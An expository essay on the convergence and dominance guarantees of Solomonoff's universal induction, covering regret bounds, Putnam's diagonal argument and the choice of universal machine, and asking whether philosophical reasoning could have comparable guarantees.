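# Convergence and dominance guarantees of universal induction, and whether philosophical reasoning could have anything like them

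## What is universal induction, and why would anyone want a version for philosophy?

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of how to predict the next item in a sequence when nobody knows what pattern, if any, the sequence follows. Ray Solomonoff founded it around 1960. His predictor takes every forecasting rule a computer could carry out, gives each a weight, and forecasts with the weighted average. It has two proven guarantees. On any sequence, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of a given computable rule by at most an amount that depends on the rule and not on the length of the sequence. And if a computable chance process generates the sequence, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities of that process.

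Philosophical reasoning has no comparable guarantees. People argue about knowledge, ethics and the mind, revise their views and sometimes seem to make progress, but no theorem describes where this process leads. Few authors have asked directly whether one could. Any attempt at an answer has to start with what the guarantees for prediction establish.

### The prediction game

A predictor receives a sequence of bits, each a 0 or a 1, one at a time. Before each bit appears, the predictor gives a probability that it will be a 1. It then incurs a loss that depends on how much probability it gave to the bit that appeared. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2018), in *Universal Prediction*, describes this as a game against Nature. Every forecast in the game is followed by a revealed outcome, which is the next bit.

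A predictor is a fixed rule that uses the bits so far to give the probability that the next bit is 1. The crudest rule always gives one half. Laplace's rule of succession, which is a little better, adds one to the number of 1s so far and divides by the number of bits so far plus two. After the bits 1, 1, it gives a probability of 3/4 to another 1.

The usual penalty is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of 2. The loss is 0 if the predictor gave probability 1 to what happened, and infinite if it gave probability 0. On the sequence 111, Laplace's rule gives the successive bits probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, for a total loss of 2, while the fifty-fifty rule has a total loss of 3. A predictor's regret is its total loss minus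 that of a chosen rival on the same sequence. Relative to Laplace's rule, the fifty-fifty rule has a regret of 1 after three 1s and of 1,013 after 1,023 of them.

Laplace's rule counts symbols and ignores their order, so it misses patterns such as alternation. On 0101 its total loss is about 4.9, against 4 for the fifty-fifty rule, and it stays higher however long the alternation continues. One could change the rule to look for alternation, but then some other pattern would defeat it. It also isn't always clear which pattern to look for. Sterkenburg's example is 010011000, which consists of the runs 0, 1, 00, 11, 000. The next bit is a 1 if the runs grow by one symbol at a time, but a 0 if they double in length. Nelson Goodman made this difficulty famous in the mid-twentieth century. The advice to extrapolate past regularities is empty until someone specifies which regularities. David Hume's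 older problem, why past regularities should be any guide at all, underlies Goodman's.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that sequence prediction covers more of inquiry than it seems to, because classification, curve fitting and concept learning can all be recast as problems of continuing a sequence. Sterkenburg is more cautious. He defends sequence prediction as general enough for its limits to be worth knowing, but grants that much of science consists in finding and confirming theories, with forecasts at most a subsidiary part. This reservation applies more strongly to philosophy, which mostly produces theories, distinctions and arguments and rarely makes forecasts.

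### Measures, programs and the universal mixture

A probability measure on sequences gives every finite sequence a probability. The empty sequence gets 1, and the probability of any sequence equals the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit extensions. The uniform measure, for example, gives each of the eight three-bit sequences 1/8. Measures and predictors are interchangeable. The measure that corresponds to Laplace's rule gives 11 a probability of 1/3 and 111 a probability of 1/4, and dividing the second by the first gives the rule's forecast of 3/4 for another 1 after 11. The total log loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of its probability, so the loss on 111 is again 2. The measure that generates the bits, if there is one, is called the true law.

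A measure is computable if a program can calculate each of its probabilities to any desired accuracy. For example, if a coin lands 1 a third of the time, the sequence 110 has probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/27, and a short program can do this multiplication for any sequence. Sterkenburg remarks that the class of computable measures is tiny in one sense and vast in another. Programs are finite texts, so we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, but a coin has too many possible biases to number, so most biases have no program. The class still includes every measure that anyone could specify well enough to calculate with.

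The theory also needs a way to compare programs. In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealised computing machine and showed that some of these machines are universal, meaning they can carry out the computation of any other machine when given its description and input. A laptop does this when it runs newly installed software. The description length K of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine compute its forecasts. The fifty-fifty rule has a very short program. A predictor for a coin whose bias runs to a thousand random binary digits will almost always need a program of about a thousand bits, because the program has to contain the digits. A different universal machine would give different values of K, but only within a fixed margin of roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond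 J. Solomonoff 1926–2009*, credit Solomonoff with the first proof of this.

The remaining ingredient is Bayesian updating, the rule for shifting weight between hypotheses as evidence comes in. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Suppose the only hypotheses are a fair coin and "always 1", and each starts with half the weight. After one 1, "always 1" has 2/3 of the weight, and after three it has 8/9. The weighted average of the two forecasts for a fourth 1 is then 17/18. A single 0 would permanently reduce the weight of "always 1" to 0 and leave all the weight on the fair coin.

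The universal mixture M does the same with every computable measure at once. In symbols,

M(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

where x is a finite sequence, the sum runs over all the measures ν in the class, and w(ν) is the positive weight that ν starts with. A common choice is w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), which halves the weight for each additional bit of description length. To forecast, one divides M of the extended sequence by M of the sequence so far. Faced with 010011000, M keeps both patterns in play with a share of the weight each, and the tenth bit eliminates at least one of them. Sterkenburg calls this an answer to Goodman's riddle by stipulation, which seems right: the starting weights settle how much each pattern counts, and somebody has to choose them.

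Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another, and no general test can identify them all in advance. The formal version of M therefore sums over semimeasures. Unlike a measure, a semimeasure allows the probabilities of a sequence's two one-bit extensions to add up to less than the probability of the sequence itself. The difference is the share of programs that have stopped producing output.

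The semimeasures in the sum are semicomputable, which means a program can produce rising estimates that converge to each probability, without ever establishing how close they are. M also belongs to this class, but no program can compute it to a stated accuracy.

We can also define M without mentioning hypotheses. If a universal machine is fed an endless series of fair coin tosses as its program, M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x. A given n-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−n), so sequences with short programs get high values. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) presents a theorem that the weighted sums and the coin-toss constructions yield exactly the same family of predictors.

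### How the theory arose

The hope of reasoning by calculation is much older than computers. Leibniz imagined people settling disputes by calculating, and on the philosopher Ian Hacking's reading, which Sterkenburg follows in his thesis, Leibniz had probabilities in mind as much as proofs. In the twentieth century Rudolf Carnap spent decades on an inductive logic meant to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He thought a mechanical procedure could often calculate this degree of support once the evidence and the hypothesis were given, though he did not think a machine could invent scientific theories.

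Solomonoff knew Carnap at the University of Chicago. In 1956 he attended the Dartmouth summer conference that gave artificial intelligence its name. Gács and Vitányi report that John McCarthy, one of the organisers, proposed there that every mathematical problem has the form "given a machine and a desired output, find an input that produces it". Solomonoff offered a counterexample, the problem of continuing a sequence from its first part. McCarthy replied that if a machine printed the first part and carried on, one might well accept what it printed next as a reasonable continuation. Nobody at the conference developed this idea further, but the coin-toss definition of M is recognisably the same idea with probabilities added.

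Solomonoff circulated the basic ideas in a report of 1960 and published them at length four years later. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he proposed four models of induction, thought it likely but not certain that all four were equivalent, and warned in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented". Around 1970 Leonid Levin, a student of the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous. Levin introduced the semicomputable semimeasures and proved that M dominates them all, meaning that for each one there is a fixed fraction such that M gives every sequence at least that fraction of the probability the semimeasure gives it. Solomonoff welcomed the new framework but disliked having a semimeasure as a predictor, and for the rest of his life he preferred to rescale M into a proper measure.

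The convergence theorem dates from 1978. As Solomonoff summarizes it in *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, the expected sum of the squared errors in M's forecasts over the whole infinite sequence is finite whenever the true law is a computable measure. The proof uses very little besides Levin's dominance property. Gács and Vitányi illustrate the result with a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered bits are random. M's forecasts approach a probability of one half for the odd-numbered bits and near-certainty of the correct digit for the even-numbered ones, even though M is given no information about π or the interleaving.

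So the formal ideal came well over a decade before its main theorem. A counterpart in philosophy would probably develop in the same order, with a definition that people can argue about coming long before a proof.

### Why look for a counterpart in philosophy

Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how people do it. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), the computer engineer Wei Dai added the practical question of how one might program a machine to do philosophy. He asked because he thought that building a safe and beneficial AI would require people, within decades, either to solve most of the outstanding problems of philosophy or to understand philosophy itself well enough to hand the work over to a machine. He was not optimistic about either, but he judged the second slightly easier and called for work on "understanding and mechanizing the process of philosophy".

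Wei Dai's argument depended on philosophy making progress, and his evidence was the history of probability and decision theory. People started with no concept of probability and learned to calculate with gambles and expected values. They then developed subjective probability, Bayesian updating and the maximisation of expected utility, and later a starting distribution based on Turing machines, which is Solomonoff's M under another name. Dai was puzzled that humans could do this, given that their foraging ancestors had no use for the ability. He suggested that almost any mind might be able to do philosophy, that the ability might be a side effect of selection for something else, or that it might have been luck, but he could not tell which explanation was right.

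In that history, universal induction is a product of philosophical progress, but Wei Dai does not treat it as final. He thought the universal prior was probably wrong or incomplete, and that an agent built around it could never discover the fault. He does not ask for a convergence theorem about philosophy. That step is an inference from comparing his question with Solomonoff's theory, and the case for it rests on precedent. Induction was also an informal practice, and philosophers disputed it for centuries before it had an exact ideal with theorems attached. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it with deduction, which already had such an ideal. In their comparison, Bayes's rule plays the role in induction that the basic inference rule of logic plays in proof, and M plays the role that the axioms of set theory play in mathematics. Philosophical reasoning uses both induction and deduction, but it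 also does things that have no accepted formal ideal, such as questioning the axioms or the prior.

The formalisation of induction is a weaker precedent than the formalisation of calculation. Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and Turing gave definitions of what a mechanical procedure can compute that looked quite different but proved equivalent, and nearly everyone now accepts that they captured the informal notion. There is no such consensus about induction. Rathmanner and Hutter think one can argue that Solomonoff solved the problem of formalising optimal inductive inference. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, because M is not computable and any computable substitute fails on some computable sequence. The disagreement is over whether an ideal that nobody can run should count as a method, and it doesn't affect the theorems. Philosophy doesn't yet have even an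 ideal of this kind, so finding one would be progress.

A version for philosophy would need three things that the prediction game has from the start. The first is a standard for the guarantee. M's total loss does not greatly exceed that of any computable rival, but philosophy has no agreed list of rivals and no agreed way of scoring them. The second is something for the reasoning to converge to. A sequence can have a true law, but philosophers dispute whether ethics or metaphysics has anything similar. The third is a replacement for revealed outcomes. M improves because it sees each bit after predicting it, but no later event shows whether a theory of personal identity is right or wrong.

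## What do dominance and the error bounds say, and how are they proved?

M's guarantees all follow from a single inequality. For every predictor ν in the class and every finite sequence x,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

This is the exact form of dominance. It holds because M(x) is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), so the sum is at least as large as that term. If ν has a 10-bit program, M gives every sequence at least 1/1,024 of the probability that ν gives it, however long the sequence is. The coin-toss definition of M yields the same inequality up to a constant factor that depends on the universal machine. Marcus Hutter uses no property of M other than dominance to derive his results in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

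### The regret bound

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ ν(x) + K(ν).

The left side is M's total log loss on x, and the first term on the right is ν's. M's regret relative to ν is therefore at most K(ν) bits, on every sequence and at every length. Sterkenburg gives the same short proof for any weighted mixture, where the bound is minus the logarithm of ν's initial weight.

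Suppose Laplace's rule has a 50-bit program. After 1,023 ones in a row, its total loss is 10 bits, so M's total loss is at most 60 bits. The fifty-fifty rule's total loss is 1,023 bits. Over any sequence of a million bits, M's average loss per bit exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most 0.00005. The program's length depends on the universal machine, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) warns that a bad enough choice of machine can make such bounds arbitrarily large.

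The regret bound holds however x was produced, even if no true law generated it. An opponent could even choose each bit after seeing M's forecast, always picking one to which M gave a probability of one half or less. M's loss on the first n bits would then be at least n, which is no better than the fifty-fifty rule's. But by the regret bound, every rival ν would have lost at least n − K(ν) on the same bits, so M does badly only where every computable predictor with a reasonably short program does badly too.

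### Three predictors and five bits

A small example mixes three predictors: a fair coin, one that always forecasts 1 with certainty, and one that forecasts the alternating sequence 10101… with certainty. Their description lengths are 1, 2 and 2 bits, so their starting weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The observed sequence is 10101.

| Bit | Mixture's probability for that bit | Fair coin's weight afterwards | "Always 1" | Alternation |
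|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 5/6 | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 |
| 0 | 9/10 | 1/9 | 0 | 8/9 |
| 1 | 17/18 | 1/17 | 0 | 16/17 |

The five probabilities in the second column multiply to 17/64, so the mixture's total loss is about 1.91. The alternation rule's loss is 0, so the mixture's regret relative to it is also about 1.91, just under the limit of 2. If the alternation continues, the regret will approach 2 but never reach it. The fair coin's loss is 5, about 3.1 more than the mixture's.

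If the fifth bit had been a 0, the alternation rule would have been ruled out as well. The mixture gave that outcome a probability of 1/18, so it would have lost about 4.2 on that bit and 6 in total. The fair coin's total would still be 5. The mixture's regret would be exactly 1, the most that a starting weight of 1/2 allows. So a mixture can lose a lot on a single bit when a pattern it gave high weight breaks, but its total regret stays within the limit.

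### A sequence with a 100-bit program

Suppose a 100-bit program prints an infinite sequence. As a predictor, this program gives each of its own bits a probability of 1, so it has zero loss. M's total loss over the whole sequence is therefore at most 100. Each time M gives the correct bit a probability below one half, it adds more than 1 to its loss, so it can make at most 100 such errors. Giving the correct bit a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.15, so M can give the correct bit a probability of 0.9 or less at most 657 times.

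The probabilities that M gives to the wrong bits also have a bounded sum. If the correct bit had probability p, the wrong one had at most 1 − p, which never exceeds ln(1/p), so the sum is at most 100 · ln 2, or about 69. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives this bound as k · ln 2 plus a constant for a sequence with a k-bit program.

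No predictor could do much better on every sequence. There are 2^100 sequences that begin with any 100 bits and then continue with 0s, and each has a program only slightly longer than 100 bits. Whatever a predictor guesses, one of these sequences makes all of its first 100 guesses wrong. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* (Hutter, 2001) uses a combinatorial argument of this kind to show that its limit on errors must be rather tight.

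### The convergence theorem

The regret bound compares M with other predictors, whereas Solomonoff's convergence theorem compares M's forecasts with the true probabilities. The theorem therefore assumes that there is a true law μ and that μ is computable. Below, E is the average over sequences, each weighted by its probability under μ.

The proof starts from the log-likelihood ratio ln(μ(x)/M(x)), which measures how much better the true law predicted x than M did. By dominance this is at most K(μ) · ln 2 for every x that μ can produce. The factor ln 2 only converts bits into the units of the natural logarithm. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) has the bound in this form, for each finite sequence separately. If it holds for each sequence, it holds for the average:

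E[ln(μ(x)/M(x))] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2.

The next step is the chain rule. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the average ratio for the whole sequence splits into one contribution per bit. If y is the true probability that the next bit is 1, and z is M's forecast, the expected contribution of that bit is

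d(y, z) = y · ln(y/z) + (1 − y) · ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

This quantity is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the forecast from the truth. It is 0 when the two agree and positive otherwise. (Because M is a semimeasure, the actual contribution can be larger than d(y, z), which does the proof no harm.)

Pinsker's inequality then relates this divergence to the ordinary squared error:

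d(y, z) ≥ 2 · (y − z)².

For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.7, the left side is about 0.087 and the right side is 0.080. The inequality holds in general because both sides are 0 when z = y, and the left side grows at least as fast as the right as z moves away from a fixed y. The left side grows at a rate of |z − y| / (z(1 − z)) and the right side at 4|z − y|, and z(1 − z) is never more than 1/4.

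It remains to add up the contributions. Twice the summed expected squared error is at most the sum of the divergences, which equals the average log-likelihood ratio or less, and that is at most K(μ) · ln 2. So

Σ E[(z − y)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

where the sum runs over all the bits of the infinite sequence. For a true law with a 100-bit program, the limit is about 34.7.

Sources differ by a factor of two in this bound. The inequality above counts only the error in the probability of a 1. In the binary case, the error in the probability of a 0 is the same size if the forecasts add up to 1, so counting both gives K(μ) · ln 2. Rathmanner and Hutter count both, and Hutter counts the errors for all symbols in his version for larger alphabets, where the error for one symbol doesn't determine the others. Bauwens and Kuznetsov write the constant ln 2 / 2 as ln √2. Many statements of the bound also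 include an extra constant that depends on the machine and on the exact definition of M. It disappears when M is the weighted sum with weights of exactly 2^(−K(ν)).

### What a finite total error implies

If the average of a total is finite, the total is finite with probability 1. Its terms must then shrink towards 0, so M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

How fast they do so is less clear. Solomonoff (2003) infers in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* that the errors in individual bits must shrink faster than 1/n, because their total doesn't depend on n. A standard textbook makes the same inference, and Hutter (2003) rejects it in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* because the errors need not shrink steadily. Hutter is right. If the squared error is 1/k² at bit number 2^k, for each positive integer k, and zero at every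 other bit, the total is about 1.6, but the squared error at bit 1,048,576 (2^20) is still 1/400, far larger than 1/n.

The bound does limit how often M can be badly wrong. The expected number of forecasts that miss the true probability by more than ε is at most the total expected squared error divided by ε². For a 100-bit law, the expected number of misses larger than 0.1 is at most about 3,470 over the whole infinite sequence, but we can't tell from the theorem when they will occur.

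M's predictions also converge for the whole future, not just the next bit. As Rathmanner and Hutter explain, with probability 1 the largest difference between the probabilities that M and the true law give to any future event shrinks to 0. Statisticians call this merging, and it matters for generalisations such as "all ravens are black". If the world contains a million ravens and the first thousand are black, Laplace's rule gives a probability close to 1 that the next one is black, but only about 0.001 that all the rest are. M's probability that no non-black raven will ever turn up tends to 1, provided that the observations come from a computable law that rules out non-black ravens.

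### How little the proof needs

The proof doesn't depend on simplicity. It works for any countable class of predictors with any positive weights that add up to at most 1, and if the true law has a starting weight of w, the error bound is half of ln(1/w). Program length matters only through the choice of weights, which determines the bound for each law. Sterkenburg concludes that dominance explains good prediction here, and that it isn't clear what Occam's razor adds. As far as the proof goes, this seems correct. Because the total weight is capped, most predictors in an infinite list must get very little, but they needn't be ranked by simplicity.

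Solomonoff's general error bound requires less than dominance, since the guaranteed fraction may shrink as the sequence grows. If a predictor gives every n-bit sequence at least a fraction α(n) of its true probability, its total squared error over n bits is at most half of ln(1/α(n)). Laplace's rule, for example, gives every n-bit sequence at least 1/(n + 1) of the probability that any biased coin gives it. So its total squared error after a million tosses is at most about 6.9, whatever the bias, including biases that no program can compute. This limit grows with n, but slowly enough that the average error per toss still goes to 0.

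Being close to M on average is a much weaker property. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) considers a predictor whose expected extra log loss is at most η bits when the universal mixture itself generates the sequences. Its total squared error under a particular law μ is still finite, but the bound now includes a term of order η · 2^K(μ), and for infinitely many laws there is an approximation whose error is that large. The construction uses an opening that the mixture considers very improbable but that one law is certain to produce. If the mixture gives the opening a probability of one in a million, replacing the next 10,000 forecasts after it with fifty-fifty guesses adds at most 0.01 bits of loss on average. Under that one law, however, the opening always occurs and all 10,000 forecasts are useless. The extra error is only of order η when averaged over laws in proportion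 to their weights, so a low average error gives little assurance about any particular law with a small weight.

### From probabilities to guesses

The convergence theorem doesn't settle whether M's guesses are right, which is often what matters. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.51 and M's forecast is 0.49, the squared error is tiny, but M guesses 0 although 1 is more likely. Hutter also points out that Solomonoff's bound allows M to make infinitely many errors in expectation where a predictor that knows the true law makes finitely many. This would happen if the chance of a wrong guess on bit n were 1/n for M and 1/n² for the informed predictor.

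Hutter's own bound does exclude it. Let both predictors guess whichever bit they consider more probable, and let G(μ) and G(M) be the expected numbers of wrong guesses in the first n rounds by the informed predictor and by M. Then

G(M) − G(μ) ≤ H + √(4 · G(μ) · H + H²),

where H is the average log-likelihood ratio from the convergence proof, so it is at most K(μ) · ln 2, plus a constant for some versions of M. With a 100-bit law, H is at most about 69. If the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, M makes at most about 1,740 more. If the informed predictor makes a million, M makes at most about 16,700 more. The excess grows like the square root of the number of unavoidable errors, so as a share of them it goes to 0.

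The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. M's guess differs from the informed predictor's only if M's forecast is on the wrong side of one half. If the true probability of the likelier bit is y, the wrong guess adds 2y − 1 to the chance of an error. M's forecast must then be off by at least y − 1/2, so the divergence on that bit is at least (2y − 1)²/2. Wrong guesses that add more to the chance of an error therefore use up more of H, the fixed limit on total divergence. The number of extra errors is largest when the divergence is spread evenly over the n bits, and it is then at most √(2nH). Hutter's proof refines this by replacing n with the number of errors, which gives a tighter bound when the informed predictor rarely errs.

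He illustrates the bound with a betting game. A dealer has two dice, one with four black faces and two white, the other with two black and four white. Each round, the dealer picks a die by some fixed computable rule and throws it. The player stakes 3 dollars on a colour and receives 5 dollars for a correct guess, so the player makes money only if fewer than 2/5 of the guesses are wrong.

A player who knows the rule always bets on the colour with four faces, is wrong a third of the time and gains 1/3 of a dollar per round on average. A player who knows the probabilities but guesses at random in proportion to them is wrong in 4/9 of the rounds and loses 2/9 of a dollar per round on average. Guessing at random in proportion to M's forecasts would cause the same problem, so a player using M should always bet on the colour to which M assigns the higher probability.

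Substituting G(μ) = n/3 into the bound and requiring fewer than 2n/5 total errors gives n > 330 · H, so in expectation the player is in profit after about 330 · ln 2 · K(μ) rounds. That is about 2,300 rounds if the dice and the dealer's rule together take 10 bits to describe, and about 22,900 if they take 100. Profit may come sooner, since this is only an upper limit. The factor of 330 is large because the informed player's error rate of 1/3 is only 1/15 below the break-even rate of 2/5.

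Hutter later extended the result to other games and to any loss with fixed upper and lower limits, such as the inconvenience of carrying an umbrella on a dry day or getting wet without one. In this setting, the bound on how many rounds it takes to make a profit grows with the inverse square of the average profit per round, so halving the average profit quadruples the bound. The result requires that the player's actions don't influence what happens next.

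### When only the answers matter

The bounds so far count errors on every bit, but in many problems only some bits matter. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The sequence consists of a film file, its label, the next film file, its label, and so on. The labelling rule may be simple, but a law that generates realistic films is complex, and K(μ) has to account for both. The convergence theorem's bound on the total error is therefore enormous, even if only the labels matter.

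They show that M learns the labels, though the error bounds are weaker than one might hope. For bits that follow a computable pattern, such as a sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before, the summed squared error is finite, but the bound they prove grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. For classification rules that run within a fixed computable time limit, the bound grows only polynomially. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, though very slowly, even when the correct label is always 0.

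Solomonoff had already described a way around the problem, which is to mix over rules that take a question and give probabilities for the answer, rather than predict questions and answers as one long sequence. The questions don't have to follow any law. If a rule with a k-bit description generates the answers, the expected squared errors over all the symbols of all the answers add up to less than k · ln 2. Bauwens and Kuznetsov likewise find that for a variant of M that treats the inputs as given, even the plain sum of the errors is finite.

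Solomonoff considers what happens if someone asks the system about algebra until its errors are small and then switches to linguistics. The errors will jump, and the bound allows for this because a rule that answers both kinds of question has a longer description than one for algebra alone. This question-and-answer version is closer to philosophy than plain sequence prediction, since philosophers want to answer questions, not predict which ones will come up. But Solomonoff's learner sees the correct answer to each question before answering the next.

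### What the two kinds of guarantee assume

Sterkenburg calls the property behind the convergence theorem reliability and the one behind the regret bound optimality. Reliability depends on the assumption that a computable law generates the sequence. Sterkenburg cites the statistician Mark Schervish's quip that nature, as far as he knows, isn't subject to the same computability limits as statisticians. The assumption is sufficient but not necessary, since M also converges on some laws that no program can compute, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Optimality restricts the competing predictors instead of the world, so M does nearly as well as any predictor in its class, whatever the world is like. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's twentieth-century defence of induction, that it will succeed if any method can.

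Success in this sense means a low total loss, which doesn't require the mixture's forecasts to converge. Hutter shows this with a mixture of coins whose possible biases have a gap between them. Suppose there are just two coins, one with a 1/4 chance of producing a 1 and the other with a 1/2 chance, and each gets half the weight. If about 37 percent of the bits are 1s, evenly spread, both coins fit the sequence equally well. Neither gains a lasting advantage, so the mixture's forecasts fluctuate between 1/4 and 1/2 forever. They have nothing to converge to because neither coin generated the sequence, but the mixture's regret relative to either coin still never exceeds 1 bit.

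The regret bound is therefore the more promising model for a subject in which people dispute whether there is any true law. Like all the guarantees for M, it still requires revealed outcomes and a scoring rule.

| Guarantee | What it limits | Does it need a computable true law? | Where it holds | Does it need revealed outcomes? | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | M's extra total loss relative to ν: at most K(ν) bits | No | On every sequence | Yes | Log loss |
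| Convergence theorem | Total squared error of M's forecasts: at most (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ) | Yes | On average over the true law; the forecasts converge with probability 1 | Yes | Squared distance from the true probability |
| Hutter's error bound | M's extra wrong guesses: at most H + √(4 · G(μ) · H + H²) | Yes | On average over the true law | Yes | One point per wrong guess |

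## What do these guarantees fail to promise?

M's guarantees cover every computable predictor and every computable law, but no program can produce M's forecasts. Switching to a different predictor would not solve this problem, because the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence.

Putnam was arguing against Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg reads him as requiring that a universal method of induction eventually pick up every computable pattern and that a computer be able to carry it out. Putnam proved that no method meets both conditions. His proof was rather involved, but Sterkenburg gives a version that takes only a few lines.

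### The diagonal argument

Let p be any computable predictor. Compute its forecast for the first bit, and choose whichever bit p gives a probability of 1/2 or less. Then compute p's forecast for the second bit, choose in the same way, and continue forever. Every step is a computation, so the resulting sequence is computable. But p loses at least 1 on every bit, so its total loss after a million bits is at least a million. The program that prints the sequence, used as a predictor, loses nothing. (A computer can't always tell whether a probability is exactly 1/2. It can always find a bit with a probability below 0.6, which leads to the same result with a smaller loss per bit.)

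For Laplace's rule, with ties going to 0, the construction produces 010101…, the alternating pattern that the rule misses. Mixing the rule with a predictor for alternation fixes this failure, but the mixture is also computable, so the construction produces another sequence on which the mixture fails.

The construction can't produce a computable sequence that defeats M, because M's forecasts converge on every such sequence.

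### Why semicomputability is not a way out

The obvious universal predictor is a mixture of all computable measures, but no program can run it, because no program can list exactly those measures. Solomonoff and Levin used the larger class of semicomputable semimeasures instead. Sterkenburg explains the move by analogy with functions on the whole numbers. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on that have a value for every number. Then the function whose value at n is fₙ(n) + 1 would be computable but would differ from every function on the list, which is a contradiction. If the list may also include functions whose programs run forever on some numbers, fₙ(n) may have no value and the contradiction disappears. A program can produce this longer list. A program can also list the semicomputable semimeasures, and their mixture M is itself a semicomputable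 semimeasure.

Each of M's forecasts is a ratio of two of its probabilities. A program can approach each probability from below, but its estimates of the ratio may move up and down. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approach the forecasts from below. If one could, it could examine longer and longer runs of 1s until it found one after which M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. Such a run must exist because M converges on the all-1s sequence. The program could then place a 0 after that run, add 1s until the forecast for another 1 again exceeds 1/2, place another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence would be computable, but M would give the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often. This contradicts the guarantee that M converges on every computable sequence.

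M's forecasts are therefore computable only in the limit. A program can produce estimates that eventually settle within any chosen distance of the forecast, but the next estimate may be worse than the last, and the program never indicates when the estimates have settled. Enlarging the class again, to all predictors that are computable in the limit, doesn't help, because Putnam's construction defeats those predictors too if it can use an imaginary device that determines which programs halt. Sterkenburg notes that the same happens at every higher level.

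Anyone who uses M has to stop computing estimates at some point and issue a forecast. The rule for when to stop must be computable, or nobody could follow it. The result is then a computable predictor, so Putnam's argument applies to it.

A defender could stop requiring that anyone be able to run the method and keep only the convergence theorem. Sterkenburg replies that the plain mixture of computable measures would then work equally well. This mixture is a proper measure, and it rests on the more natural assumption that a computable measure generates the data.

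### The choice of universal machine

The values of K on any two universal machines differ by at most a fixed margin, but Sterkenburg points out that this limits the effect of the choice of machine only if one fixes the machines first. The difference per bit then goes to 0 as the sequences get longer. If one instead fixes the sequence or the hypothesis first, one can choose machines that make the difference as large as one likes.

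Given any hypothesis ν and an ordinary universal machine, we can build a second machine that runs the ordinary programs only if a million 0s precede them, and that reserves all its shorter programs for hypotheses other than ν. The second machine is still universal, but K(ν) on it is at least a million. If ν is the true law, the upper bound on M's total squared error is at least about 347,000, compared with about 35 for a law with a 100-bit program.

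The machine also affects what M expects next. Suppose that "ten 0s, then 1s forever" has a 1-bit program and "0s forever" has a 20-bit program. After ten 0s, both hypotheses fit the data, so their weights still favour a switch to 1s by 524,288 to 1. An eleventh 0 eliminates the first hypothesis, but the machine may have other short programs for switches after eleven 0s, twelve 0s and so on. M's regret relative to "0s forever" still can't exceed 20 bits, which limits how often M can confidently predict a switch that doesn't come.

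Any two versions of M dominate each other, and if a computable law generates the sequence, both converge to its probabilities with probability 1. This is the usual reply to concerns about the choice of machine, but it doesn't help at any particular time. In *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference* (2019), the philosopher of science John Norton observes that in Bayesian reasoning, for any fixed body of evidence, a suitable choice of starting probabilities can produce any final ratio between two hypotheses. Suppose the evidence favours one hypothesis over another by a million to one, or about 20 bits. If the favoured hypothesis's program is 30 bits longer, its starting probability was about a billion times smaller than the other's, so it is still about a thousand times less probable.

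### Two replies that conflict

A common reply to the objection that M is incomputable is that we can approximate it. We limit the length of the programs and the number of steps each may run, and the result approaches M as the limits increase. But Sterkenburg relays an argument that defenders of Solomonoff induction can't combine this reply with their claim that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering. That claim relies on different versions of M dominating each other, and computable approximations need not dominate each other.

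Putnam's construction shows why two computable approximations of M can disagree forever, even on the same data. A computable approximation gives the first n bits of its own diagonal sequence a probability of at most 2^(−n), so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of 0. Another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. Laplace's rule illustrates the effect, though it is hardly a serious approximation of M. On 010101…, its forecasts settle near 1/2, while those of an equal mixture of Laplace's rule and the alternation rule approach certainty.

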